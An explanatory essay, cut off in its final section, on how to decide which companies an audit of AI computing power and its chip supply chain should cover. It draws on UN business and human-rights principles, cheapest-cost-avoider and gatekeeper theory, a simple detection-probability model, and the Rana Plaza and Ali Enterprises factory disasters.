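# Which companies an audit of AI computing power and its chip supply chain should cover

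## Who are the parties behind AI computing power, and what is an audit's scope?

AI computing power, usually shortened to compute, is the capacity of specialised chips to do the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it sits in data centres, in servers that each hold several of these chips. Ore processors, chip designers, factories, resellers, data-centre operators and AI companies in many countries each do part of the work of making, supplying and running these servers. Governments, customers and campaign groups want assurance about that work, for instance that nobody used forced labour to build the hardware, or that it did not go on to serve a customer whom export law excludes. An audit can provide some of that assurance, but only about the companies and activities it covers, so somebody has to decide beforehand which ones to include.

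### The route of one AI server

At the start of a server's supply chain, smelters and refiners buy ore from mines and traders and turn it into metal: tin for solder, tantalum for capacitors, and tungsten and gold for electrical connections. Once ore from several mines has gone into the same furnace, it is hard to tell from the metal which mine it came from, so the smelter's purchase records are important.

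A chip starts with a designer. Nvidia, the largest, owns no chip factory. The OECD survey *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts Nvidia's share of the graphics chips used for AI at over 80 per cent. The designer sends its plans to a foundry, the factory that forms the circuits on silicon wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the dominant foundry, with about 90 per cent of contracts for the most advanced chips. A packaging and testing firm then cuts up the wafer, fits the chips into protective casings and tests them. Specialists such as ASE and Amkor do this for many kinds of chip, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly package and test AI chips in-house, so the foundry and the packager may well be the same company.

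These narrow stretches are control points, links where a few companies handle most of the supply. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the industry, gives scores of 8,100 for advanced packaging (TSMC's share of roughly 90 per cent, squared), 4,174 for the fast memory beside the processor, and only 1,410 for cloud infrastructure, where the top three firms hold 63 per cent.

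After packaging, server makers such as Supermicro, Hewlett Packard and Dell combine the chips with thousands of cheaper networking, electrical and cooling parts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this segment as much harder to trace than earlier ones because it has so many components, and places it in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. Some servers go straight to a large customer. Others go to a distributor, which resells them, perhaps to a smaller reseller. A distributor's shipping papers show where a server went first, but it may have moved since.

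Once the server reaches a data centre, the owner of the building supplies space, power and cooling. The host operates the chips and gives others access to them. Owner and host may be the same company or landlord and tenant. Cloud providers then sell access to AI developers, according to OECD analysts. Google, Amazon and Microsoft lead that market, followed by smaller specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius. A compute reseller rents capacity from a host and sells it on, so the host's accounts are in the reseller's name, and only the reseller may know who is using the chips. Distributors, brokers and compute resellers are all intermediaries between a supplier or host and the actual user.

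The last group is the companies that turn compute into a product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a developer as a company that trains a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing model can do. A deployer puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the model. For example, a bank that offers its customers a chatbot built on another company's model is a deployer, and the customers who use it are end users.

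Each of these parties controls something different. The table lists the records that each kind of business would ordinarily keep, but it doesn't show how well any particular company keeps them.

| Party | What it controls | Records it would ordinarily hold |
|---|---|---|
| Smelter or refiner | Which ore it buys and mixes | Purchases, declared mines of origin, weights in and out |
| Chip designer | The design and the first sale of the chip | Design files, foundry orders, sales by customer |
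| Foundry | Factory capacity and whose designs it accepts | Customer identities, wafer counts, payroll |
| Packaging and testing firm | Final assembly and testing of the chip | Chip counts, test results, payroll |
| Server maker | Choice of parts and subcontractors | Supplier lists, serial numbers, first buyers |
| Distributor | Who receives the hardware next | Invoices, shipping papers, customer checks |
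| Data-centre owner | The building, its power and physical entry | Leases, electricity use, entry logs |
| Host | Who can use the chips, and how many of them | Customer accounts, usage and billing logs |
| Compute reseller | Who gets the capacity it has rented | Its own customer list, contracts, payments |
| Developer | How it trains, tests and secures a model | Training records, allocation of compute, safety tests |
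| Deployer | The purpose and setting of use | Use logs, complaints, instructions to staff |
| End user | The particular request | Its own files and outputs |

Nobody has a full register of who deals with whom. The closest public equivalent is a dataset that Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They treat the industry as a network in which one organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Starting from 36 large model providers, their software searched the web month by month from November 2022, and a language model extracted the relationships described in each document. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers removed those that seldom appeared. Of the 50 entries they checked by hand, 45 were right on every field, one had the wrong status, and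 four had sources that could no longer be checked.

This is a good source of leads for someone planning an audit, but a relationship's absence from it is weak evidence that the relationship doesn't exist. The searches were in English, used only public documents and started from the model companies, so coverage is thinner for companies further from them in the supply chain. Counted month by month, four in five of the relationships rest on a single document. The roles that Cen and colleagues list start with chip designers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers, and leave out smelters. An investigator of smuggled chips would want to see private sales through brokers, but these are unlikely to have been announced publicly.

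### One company, several roles

One company can fill several of the table's twelve rows. Google designs its own AI chips, runs data centres, rents out computing power, trains models and offers the public an assistant built on them. Cen and colleagues describe OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. The French developer Mistral has begun building its own computing capacity. According to the OECD survey, Nvidia has agreed to buy, through 2032, any capacity left unsold by CoreWeave, one of the hosts that use its chips. Nvidia could therefore become a customer of CoreWeave as well as its supplier.

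Smaller cases are easier to miss. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates the users of AI infrastructure from its hosts, its integrators (who set it up) and its developers, and points out that an organisation with its own machine on the premises is user and host at once. If that organisation rents out spare capacity, it becomes a host to strangers as well, and a list of well-known cloud companies would not include it. (The word "developer" needs watching here. In that paper an infrastructure developer makes hardware or system software, whereas for Brundage and colleagues a developer makes AI models.)

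An audit plan that names only "Google" or "cloud companies" leaves most of its scope unclear. The scope is much clearer if the plan names a specific activity, such as "the renting of AI chips to outside customers, at these data centres, in 2026" or the training of models on rented machines. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, a company does not become a developer by hosting a service on which customers adjust existing models, but a customer might become one if it adds significantly to what the model can do. Two companies can therefore be using the same server for different activities at the same time, and only a scope that names the activity will assign each one to the right company.

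### Audits, and three other kinds of check

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation, by a qualified party, against stated claims or standards. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adds that the process should be independent and documented. It defines scope as the "extent and boundaries of an audit", which generally covers locations, organisational units, functions, activities and processes, and the time period being audited. Locations can be virtual, meaning online environments where people work or provide a service from anywhere. Virtual locations matter for computing power because a customer can use a chip from another country.

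Journalists and officials often use "audit" loosely for checks that yield different kinds of evidence. Suppose a distributor sells 200 AI servers to a data centre in Malaysia.

Before agreeing to the sale, the distributor's staff look up who owns the data centre and ask what it will do with the servers and for whom. This is due diligence, in which a company investigates the risks in its own dealings and responds to them. The part that covers the customer's identity, ownership and purpose is a know-your-customer check. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued guidance that exporters, re-exporters and data-centre operators should do strict screening of this sort. Due diligence can be thorough, but the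 company doing it stands to profit from the sale.

Next, the distributor may need a licence. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's summary of a rule that BIS issued in November 2026, lists Malaysia among the destinations that now require a licence for advanced chips, with an exception for certain US-related parties. Officials decide in advance whether the law permits a transaction, largely based on what the applicant has declared. A licence is therefore evidence that they accepted the plan, but not of what happened after delivery.

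Some months later, a government official might visit Malaysia to count the servers. This would be an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared and are being used as declared. The inspector acts under public authority, and a bad result can lead to penalties. But finding 200 servers in the right racks wouldn't show who is logged in to them from abroad. The inspector would also need the host's account records for that.

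An auditor, by contrast, might never visit Malaysia. If hired to examine the distributor's export compliance over a year, the auditor would draw a sample of sales, which might not include the Malaysian one. The auditor would then compare the invoices, delivery papers and customer files for those sales and report whether the distributor had followed the standard it claimed to follow.

These categories overlap. ISO sorts audits into first-party (internal), second-party (by a customer or other interested party) and third-party, and places statutory and regulatory audits in the third group alongside certification. So a government's examination can count as an audit in ISO's terms, and a buyer's audit of its supplier can be part of the buyer's due diligence. It is still useful to distinguish the four when reading evidence, because the meaning of a clean result depends on who did the checking and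 what they were entitled to see.

### Harm in production and harm in use

The records an auditor needs depend on the type of harm. Harm in production is harm done while people make chips or AI systems. For example, a factory making parts for our server might keep its migrant workers' passports until they have paid off the recruiter who found them the job. Withheld passports and recruitment debt are familiar warning signs of forced labour, but inspecting the product would reveal neither. An auditor has to trace the supply chain back from the finished server, through the server maker and its subcontractors, to the packaging plant, the foundry and the smelter. This means reading payrolls and recruitment contracts and talking to workers where their managers can't hear.

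Harm in use is harm done with the chips, or with their computing power, after manufacture. For example, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS's main aim in the November 2026 rule was to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of American compute in third countries. These rentals happen after the chips leave the factory, so the factory's payroll would not help an auditor find them. The auditor has to trace the chips forward from the factory, through the distributor and the host, to any compute reseller and the final customer.

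From the server maker, an auditor can follow the supplier list back to the mines or the sales ledger forward to the users. An audit there that claimed to cover both harms would really be two audits, done by people with different skills. Some attempts to prevent harm in use start far upstream, though, by controlling who can get chips made. Under the November 2026 rule, foundries and packaging firms also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the chip's designer lacks approved or authorised status, as Holland & Knight explain.

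### One party, several parties, or a duty to check

Someone commissioning an audit on a limited budget could spend all of it on one party. Brundage and colleagues make the case for developers, and want auditors to have deep access to their non-public information. They argue that a safety improvement in a model benefits every application built on it, and that an audit of a company further downstream would be fully credible only if the underlying model had been audited too. Their proposal excludes companies that only deploy models, though they grant that good risk management will probably also need assessments of particular sectors and deployments. Their argument holds for faults in models, but developers are upstream only of applications and far downstream of smelters. Even a flawless audit of a developer would not show whether a parts factory was holding its workers' passports or who a compute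 reseller's customers were.

Auditing several parties covers more of the supply chain and lets auditors check one company's books against another's. If a distributor's invoices show 200 servers and the host can account for only 150, an auditor with access to both has found a discrepancy that neither set of books would reveal alone. But this approach requires more auditors, who must deal with confidentiality terms in more contracts and match records that the companies never designed to match.

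The remaining option is to make one party responsible for checking the others. BIS took this approach in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips should obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, and access through an intermediary counts. Katten add that if the data centre withholds the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This lets a government put pressure on data centres that its own inspectors would struggle to visit.

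The weakness is that a company often has limited visibility beyond the partners with whom it has contracts. Cen and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon", a term they take from Cobbe, Veale and Singh. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the innovation company Plexal and the Oxford cyber-security centre GCSCC, reports that 78 per cent of participants in a workshop had only limited or partial visibility of their own organisation's AI supply chain. The figure is consistent with such a limit, but it is an indication at best, because only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey. A supplier with such limited visibility can meet its duty by collecting signed assurances that it has no means of testing. An auditor could then examine how carefully the supplier collected them and still not know whether the data centre's assurances were true.

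## How does one decide which parties an audit should cover?

Six tests help an audit's planners decide which parties to cover. They concern how a party is involved in the harm, whether it could prevent that harm, whether it holds evidence that nobody else has, how many parties of its kind there are, how easily the activity could move to a party outside the audit, and how much money and confidentiality would be lost by auditing it. The tests come from human-rights standards, the economics of accident law and the practice of mineral audits, and they often lead to different choices.

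Suppose the data centre in Malaysia that bought 200 AI servers rents 50 of them to a compute reseller, which knowingly lets a customer in a prohibited country use them. Suppose also that the factory holding its workers' passports because of their recruitment debts made the servers' cables.

### Causing harm, contributing to it, or only having a link to it

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. Principle 13 asks companies to avoid causing or contributing to harm through their own activities, which include failures to act. It also asks them to try to prevent or reduce harms they are directly linked to, even if they didn't contribute. The cable factory that holds its workers' passports causes the harm. The recruiter contributes if he told the factory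 to hold them as security. The server maker that bought the cables may have done neither, but the harm is still directly linked to its product.

Under Principle 19, a company's response should depend on how it is involved in the harm and on its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. According to Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017), a company that causes harm should stop it and remedy it, and a company that contributes to harm should do the same to the extent of its contribution. A company that is only directly linked to the harm has no duty to remedy it, but it should use its leverage or try to gain more, for instance by acting jointly with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how leaving would affect the people affected by the harm.

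It is hardest for a company to leave an essential supplier with no reasonable substitute, such as the only foundry able to make a chip designer's chips. Under the United Nations commentary, the worse the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before deciding whether to leave. While it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse and should accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

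Ruggie (2016), who wrote the principles, says that a direct link extends through supply-chain relationships "at whatever tier". Whether it also extends forward, to customers, is disputed. OECD Watch's *Downstream due diligence* argues that it does, and the commentary on Principle 17 supports this by listing "certain suppliers' or clients'" operating context among the reasons to give a relationship priority. Business at OECD, which represents employers, replies that supply chains often run beyond any one company's control, and that due diligence is a standard of effort, not a guarantee against harm. That is a fair point about what an auditor should conclude, since finding confiscated passports at the cable factory does not by itself show that the server maker was careless.

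On this test alone, then, hardly anyone in the chain falls outside the audit, since almost every company has a link to some harm. The test is more useful for deciding what to ask at each place. At the factory, the auditor should find out whether the workers have their passports back and who will repay their recruitment fees. At the server maker, the question is what it did with its leverage. (Renting chips to a prohibited customer breaks export law and may or may not violate anybody's human rights, so for harm in use the three categories are sometimes only an analogy. By that analogy the reseller causes the harm, and a host that ignored obvious warning signs contributes to it.)

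### Who could have prevented it

The party to blame and the party best placed to help may be different companies. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) addresses this problem by asking where the law should put the costs of accidents and pollution. If efficiency is the aim, society wants to minimize the cost of the harm plus the cost of avoiding it. With perfect knowledge and costless negotiation, efficiency would not depend on who bore the cost at the start, because people would keep making deals until no further deal could help one of them without hurting another. In practice people lack information and negotiation is expensive, so the paper puts the cost on the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider, an idea also used in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff,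 1972).

The factory is plainly the cheapest avoider for the passports, since it could return them immediately. The cheapest avoider is harder to identify for the rented servers. The reseller could turn the customer away and lose only the rent, but it has chosen not to. The host could check who is logging in, and the distributor could have asked more questions before the sale. It isn't obvious which of these would cost least per case prevented.

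When it is unclear who can avoid a harm most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whichever party can most easily use the market to induce the cheapest avoider to act. This is a reasonable justification for the American rule that makes chip suppliers collect a foreign data centre's customer checks. The supplier already has a contract with the data centre and can make the checks a condition of sale, whereas a foreign official has no such contract and would have to negotiate for access. This approach works only while the supplier has something the data centre wants. Once the servers are installed and paid for, the supplier's only leverage may be repairs and the next order.

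Calabresi and Melamed treated efficiency, the distribution of wealth and "other justice reasons" as separate grounds for entitlements, and they allowed for entitlements that nobody may sell. A worker's freedom to leave a job is a natural candidate for one of these. Audit planners should not weigh that freedom against the price of cables, but they can still sensibly ask which company can protect it at the lowest cost.

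Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, took up the case of people who neither commit a wrong nor mainly profit from it, but could stop it by refusing to cooperate. He had lawyers and accountants in mind, whose clients can't easily commit certain frauds without them. Making such gatekeepers liable is attractive only under four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full:

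- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little private reason to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

The Malaysian host meets most of these conditions. Its prohibited customer is abroad, probably beyond the reach of American penalties, and the host earns money from the rental, so it has little private reason to look closely. It can cut off access within minutes and already keeps account records. It may fall short on the third condition, because the customer may rent from someone else. A chip designer does worse on that condition because, although it can refuse a sale, it usually won't know about a rental two contracts later.

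Kraakman also described different jobs for a gatekeeper, and an auditor would examine something different for each. In Zittrain's summary, a whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer refuses people who fail some simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. A distributor that screens orders against a list of banned companies is a bouncer, so its auditor can test the screening on a sample of orders. A host that monitors how customers use its chips is closer to a chaperone. Auditing it means judging how well it responded to ambiguous signs over months, which takes longer and requires more skill.

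These theories are about who should be liable for harm. An audit is not a penalty, but the theories still apply because an audit also imposes costs and may be the only way to learn whether a gatekeeper is doing its job. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), gatekeeper liability is justified only where, together with the liability of the wrongdoers themselves, it deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this is hard to establish. An audit planner has to show the same thing about an audit. If spending the money on prosecuting compute resellers would deter more wrongdoing, a new audit of hosts needs some other justification.

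### Unique evidence and control points

Some evidence, such as the invoice for the 200 servers, exists in two places, and seeing both copies helps an auditor only if they might differ. Other evidence, such as the host's logs or the reseller's customer list, may have only one holder. The cable workers know whether they can get their passports back, but an auditor won't find that in any document further along the chain.

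Evidence must also be trustworthy, which depends partly on the interests of the party that holds it. Only the reseller has its customer list, but it also has the strongest motive to falsify it. The host's login records may identify the customer less directly, but an innocent host has less reason to alter them.

An audit costs less when it has fewer parties to visit, and the minerals trade has built its audit method on this. The OECD (2011), an intergovernmental economic organisation, published guidance for minerals from conflict areas that applies to every company in the supply chain that supplies or uses the minerals it covers, whatever its position or its leverage over suppliers. The independent audits, however, mainly cover smelters and refiners. In its shorter guide for miners, traders and smelters, the OECD recommends that "smelters/refiners or other 'control points'" have a third party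 verify their due diligence. It also recommends that miners and traders open their sites and documents to the auditors and help arrange visits to suppliers the audit team selects.

The smelter is therefore the company under audit, but the auditors can follow its purchases back to people it has never met. The same device could work for computing power. An audit of our host could include a contractual right to see the customer files of any reseller that rents from it, which would get the auditor the reseller's unique evidence without a separate audit of every reseller. (Whether smelter audits have worked well is a separate matter, and depends on how the auditors used their access.)

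*Spotlight*, from the fashion-trade publication texfash, quotes a practitioner named Abelson on the control points in a supply chain, or "choke points". Abelson describes these as stages where the material changes form, where relatively few actors handle a significant amount of it, and where those actors have a better view upstream. In cotton, traders and spinners are candidates. Abelson adds that a choke point need not meet every criterion and that one chain can have several.

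The last criterion, a better view upstream, was made for harm in production. For harm in use, an auditor needs a company with a good view downstream, and the same company rarely has both. Advanced packaging is highly concentrated and packaging firms see the chips leave, so it is an excellent control point for counting how many chips exist. It is a poor one for finding our prohibited customer, because a packaging firm has no reason to know who will be renting the chips two years later. The passport example involves a different limit. Ore arrives at a smelter with purchase papers that an auditor can trace, but a cable arrives at the server maker with nothing to show how the factory treated the person who made it.

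### Whether the activity would simply move

Suppose that the host, expecting an audit, drops the reseller. The prohibited customer will still look for computing power elsewhere. If unaudited hosts have chips to rent, the audit will only have moved the harm from one company to another. Factory managers can respond to audits similarly, by sending orders to unauthorised subcontractors that the auditors never visit.

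Zittrain describes how American courts pursued online copyright infringement through intermediaries. Early services had central operators whom a court could order to block material. Newer file-sharing software let users exchange files directly, often with no central website or service to shut down. The record industry's side won its Supreme Court case against Grokster, a file-sharing company, but Zittrain judged that the victory had no practical effect on how such software was distributed and used. The control point had disappeared, and he expected regulators to turn to software developers, a less welcome set of intermediaries.

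Chips are physical objects and expensive to make, so they can't bypass intermediaries as completely as songs did. Activity still moves much more easily at some links in the chain than at others. A designer of advanced AI chips has very few foundries to choose from, while a buyer has many resellers, and a new reseller needs little more than a bank account and a rented office. By this test, the audit should favour links where companies are hard to replace, or cover most of the likely replacements.

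### Cost and confidentiality

An audit costs the auditor's fee and also takes up the audited company's time. *Reporting requirements in social and environmental due diligence legislation* notes that suppliers, especially small ones and those far upstream, frequently complain of audit fatigue as one buyer after another sends requests. A cable factory with 40 workers may have one person handling all the requests, who can't deal with the passports while filling in near-identical questionnaires. Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties. If hosts have to investigate every customer, a hospital that rents chips to analyse scans will have to disclose more and wait longer, though it has done nothing wrong.

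The leading standards treat confidentiality as a limit on what a company publishes, though companies often cite it to keep auditors out altogether. Principle 21 of the United Nations text protects "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality" when a company communicates with the public. The OECD guide mentions business confidentiality in its step on public reporting, which comes just after the step that recommends giving auditors access. Both allow a company to withhold secrets from the published report while showing the underlying documents to an auditor who must keep them confidential. This is easier for invoices than for some of a host's data, because customers' contracts may bar the host from showing their files to anyone. The auditor may then have to rely on account names, payments and hours of use, which could be enough to identify a suspicious customer.

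### When the tests point to different companies

The table applies the six tests to the rented servers. Its entries are judgements about this example, not measurements of the industry.

| Test | Chip designer | Host | Compute reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | A link at most | A link, or a contribution if it ignored warning signs | Causes the harm |
| Power to prevent | Can refuse the first sale | Can cut off access at once | Can refuse the customer |
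| Unique evidence | Little about users | Logins and hours of use | The customer's name, if recorded truthfully |
| Number of parties | Few | Many, with a few very large | Unknown |
| Ease of moving elsewhere | Hard | Moderate | Easy |
| Cost and confidentiality | Few visits, design secrets | Customers' data | Cheap to visit, hard to find |

Evidence should carry more weight than blame in choosing whom to audit, because an auditor can report only what it has evidence for. The reseller is the most to blame but in some ways the least rewarding to audit, since its records are suspect and it can close next month and reopen under another name. The host only rented out its machines, but it has better evidence and can end the rental. Blame matters after the audit, when a regulator can use the host's records to penalise the reseller.

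This arrangement is unfair to an innocent company, which bears the disruption caused by somebody else's offence. *Beware of the Watchdog*, a paper in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, notes that proposals for gatekeeper liability usually justify the burden by its good results, and it examines whether that moral justification holds. An audit is less unfair than a fine, and less unfair still if someone other than the host pays for it, perhaps through a charge on all rentals.

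In the passport case, the cable factory is the right choice on blame, prevention and evidence. But a server contains thousands of cheap parts, and there may be hundreds of factories like this one. The server maker looks like a far better choice on numbers and cost, but its files are unlikely to include anything about the passports. An auditor could get the list of suppliers from the server maker and then choose factories to visit, though only the visits are likely to reveal the harm.

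### How much a second audit adds

Basic probability shows why adding the benefit of auditing designers to the benefit of auditing hosts can give a misleading estimate of the benefit of auditing both.

Let *s* be the share of the illicit flow that passes through the audited parties at one link, and *d* the probability that an audit there detects a case that does pass through. An audit of that link catches a fraction *s·d* of all cases, and a case escapes it with probability 1 − *s·d*. If the audits are independent, so that escaping one says nothing about the chance of escaping the next, the probability of escaping all of them is the product of these terms. The probability of detection is then

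P = 1 − Π(1 − *s·d*)

where Π means "multiply across all the audited links".

For illustration, suppose that audited designers account for 90 per cent of the illicit flow but that their sales files seldom reveal a diversion, so *s* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.1. Audited hosts handle less of it, but their logs are much more revealing, so *s* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5. Out of 1,000 illicit rentals, the designer audit catches 90 and the host audit 300. Independence means that 27 of these are the same cases (9 per cent of 300), so together the audits catch 363:

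P = 1 − (1 − 0.09)(1 − 0.30) = 1 − 0.91 × 0.70 = 0.363

The designer audit has added 63 cases, from a link in the supply chain that handles far more of the flow. If the host audit would have caught every case the designer audit catches, the designer audit adds nothing, and detection falls to 0.30.

Real audits tend towards that second result because they rely on shared paperwork. The data centre hosting the servers fills in a declaration of who will use them, the distributor files it, and the designer receives a copy. Later, one auditor reads the declaration at the designer and another reads it at the host. Both will probably notice an address that doesn't exist, but both will accept a careful lie when they read it, and only the host's auditor has logins that could contradict it. So the designer audit catches mostly clumsy cases, which the host audit would have found as well.

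A similar problem arises among the banks, lawyers and accountants who work on the same share offering. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, extends Kraakman's theory to gatekeepers whose ability to deter fraud is interdependent, and traces gaps in American securities law to the way the work is split among them. This kind of dependence can even make two audits detect less than one. If a clean report on the designer reassures the host's auditor, who then works less hard, *d* at the host might fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Even if the audits' findings are otherwise independent, detection drops to 1 − 0.91 × 0.76, or about 0.308, which is barely higher than for the host audit alone. With complete overlap it would be 0.24, which is lower than for the host audit alone.

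Two audits can also overlap less than they would if their detections were independent. If the designer's auditors concentrated on sales to hosts that nobody audits and still caught 90 cases, none would be among the host audit's 300, and detection would reach 0.39. A planner adding a second audit should therefore look for one that uses different evidence or covers a different part of the flow, and put less weight on the second company's size.

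The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much displacement reduces detection. If a third of the illicit customers at audited hosts move to unaudited ones, the hosts' *s* falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and joint detection falls from 0.363 to 0.272. The designers' *s* is unchanged, because the unaudited hosts use the same designers' chips. The formula is useful for comparing plans under stated assumptions and for finding which assumption the choice depends on. A government can't use it to measure how much smuggling it is missing, because nobody can observe *s* or *d* directly when the undetected cases are unknown, and a designer's share of the market may be very different from its share of the illicit flow.

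### Whether a wide scope spreads the money too thinly

Whoever controls the budget will object that covering another link in the supply chain takes auditors away from the links already covered. A superficial audit of twelve kinds of company could easily find less than a thorough audit of one, and it might also give false reassurance.

In the example, the objection is partly right. The designer audit raised detection from 0.30 to 0.363 at best, under independence. Host audits alone would catch slightly more than that if the same money extended them from 60 to 73 per cent of the illicit flow, with *d* still at 0.5, or raised *d* at the hosts already audited from 0.5 to just over 0.6. With complete overlap, any improvement in the host audits would be a better use of the money than auditing designers.

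But a wide scope doesn't require equal effort everywhere. The United Nations commentary says that a company with very many entities in its value chain may be unable to examine them all, and should start with the areas where the risk is most significant. Under these principles, severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. The OECD guide has companies review basic information about the whole mineral supply chain, then look more closely where they find red flags, including through assessments on the ground. One red flag is a country that declares more ore than its known reserves or expected production could plausibly supply. The equivalent for computing power might be a small data centre that buys more servers than its electricity connection could run.

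A tiered plan, which checks every host quickly and then audits the most suspicious in depth, beats a few random deep audits only if the quick checks produce good enough warning signs. Suppose that four of 20 hosts are hiding prohibited customers and the audit budget is 100 working days. A deep audit takes 20 days and detects a guilty host half the time. Deep audits of five randomly chosen hosts would reach one guilty host on average, and so detect an average of half a case. Two-day checks of all 20 hosts would take 40 days and leave enough time for three deep audits. To match the random plan, at least one in three of the hosts chosen for those audits must be guilty, compared with one in five of all hosts. If two of the three are guilty, the tiered plan finds twice as many cases as the random plan. If the quick checks reveal nothing useful, the tiered plan finds fewer, because the checks have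 used 40 per cent of the budget.

Companies can also pass quick checks by looking ordinary. A reseller planning to serve prohibited customers is less likely to be noticed if it rents from a large host in a low-risk country, keeps its paperwork in order and places modest orders. A planner can guard against this by using one of the three deep audits on a host chosen at random, though this leaves one fewer for hosts with known warning signs.

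## What went wrong when factory audits stopped at the main supplier?

Under pressure from campaigners and journalists, Western clothing companies began writing codes of conduct for their suppliers in the late 1990s, and they paid auditors to check compliance. These checks, known as social audits, usually covered the factory that had taken the order. Auditors sometimes missed a danger there because it wasn't on their checklist, or missed one elsewhere because the factory had sent the work to a site they didn't visit. In other cases, they checked the right factory for the right dangers and still passed it, which a wider scope would not have prevented.

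### Rana Plaza: nobody asked about the building

On 24 April 2013, an eight-storey building called Rana Plaza, near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed on the people working in its five clothing factories. *Lost in Translation*, Doorey's legal study of the aftermath, gives 1,130 dead and 2,520 injured, though other counts of the dead differ by a handful. The owners had illegally added floors to what was originally a six-storey block of offices and shops. Managers at New Wave, one of the factories, had ordered staff back to work despite public warnings that the building was unsafe.

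Auditors had visited New Wave, a subcontractor that sewed clothes for Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer. Loblaw knew about the arrangement and had approved it. Its code required suppliers to keep a "safe and healthy workplace", and it hired the firm Bureau Veritas to check. Loblaw could have ordered an audit that covered the building's structure, but it chose Bureau Veritas's "basic audit", which did not. After the building collapsed, Loblaw's executive chairman acknowledged that this gap had exposed workers to unacceptable risk.

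The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited another of the factories, Phantom Apparel, in June 2012. According to *More for show than safety*, by the legal campaign group ECCHR, a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a business association, commissioned the audit. Human Rights Watch (2018) reports that TÜV used the association's procedures, which TÜV said did not cover fire or building safety. So the association had set the audit's scope in advance, and neither its member nor the auditor changed it.

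Yet TÜV's report described the quality of the building's construction as good, as ECCHR points out. ECCHR and others complained to the German government's contact point for the OECD guidelines on multinational companies. According to TÜV Rheinland's press statement *Bangladesh* (2018), the contact point replied that the audit had not covered the building's structure and that social auditors have no expertise in structural analysis. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the auditors should have foreseen the collapse, but a poor defence of calling the construction good, since a buyer might have relied on that description.

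An engineer could have told the buyers that the building was unsafe, but they might not have acted. Bureau Veritas had reported in 2011 that a seventh storey was under construction, and had sent Loblaw photographs of illegal floors jutting out over the original building. In 2011 and 2012 it reported 30 violations of Loblaw's code at New Wave, including a failure to produce a business licence. Doorey found that Loblaw did not follow up on any of them. The danger was not new either, since a sweater factory had collapsed in 2005, killing 65 workers, and a five-storey building in 2006, killing 22.

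Victims sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario, arguing that Loblaw had accepted responsibility for its suppliers' workers by adopting the code and the audits. A judge dismissed the case in 2017, finding that Loblaw had no control over New Wave, and ordered the plaintiffs to pay the two companies more than 2.3 million Canadian dollars in costs. The judge also praised Loblaw's programme and wanted the law to encourage others like it. This reflects a real concern that companies may decide not to audit if auditing makes them liable for harm. Doorey replies that the judgment rewards programmes that nobody enforces.

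The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2018. According to Law Times's summary of the ruling, an auditor might owe workers a duty, but only within the scope of what it had undertaken to inspect. Bureau Veritas had not undertaken to inspect the structure, so it owed the workers no duty to do so. The ruling is a sensible reading of a contract, but it gives auditors a reason to promise as little as possible, because they might later be held liable for anything they agree to check.

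### Ali Enterprises: fire safety was on the list

On 11 September 2012, seven months before Rana Plaza collapsed, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by the labour-rights group Clean Clothes Campaign, cites official counts of 259 and 262. It explains that the exact number is unknown because many bodies were burnt beyond recognition and most of the workers had no formal contract. Police estimated that 1,293 people were in the building, but the factory had registered only 268 with the social security office.

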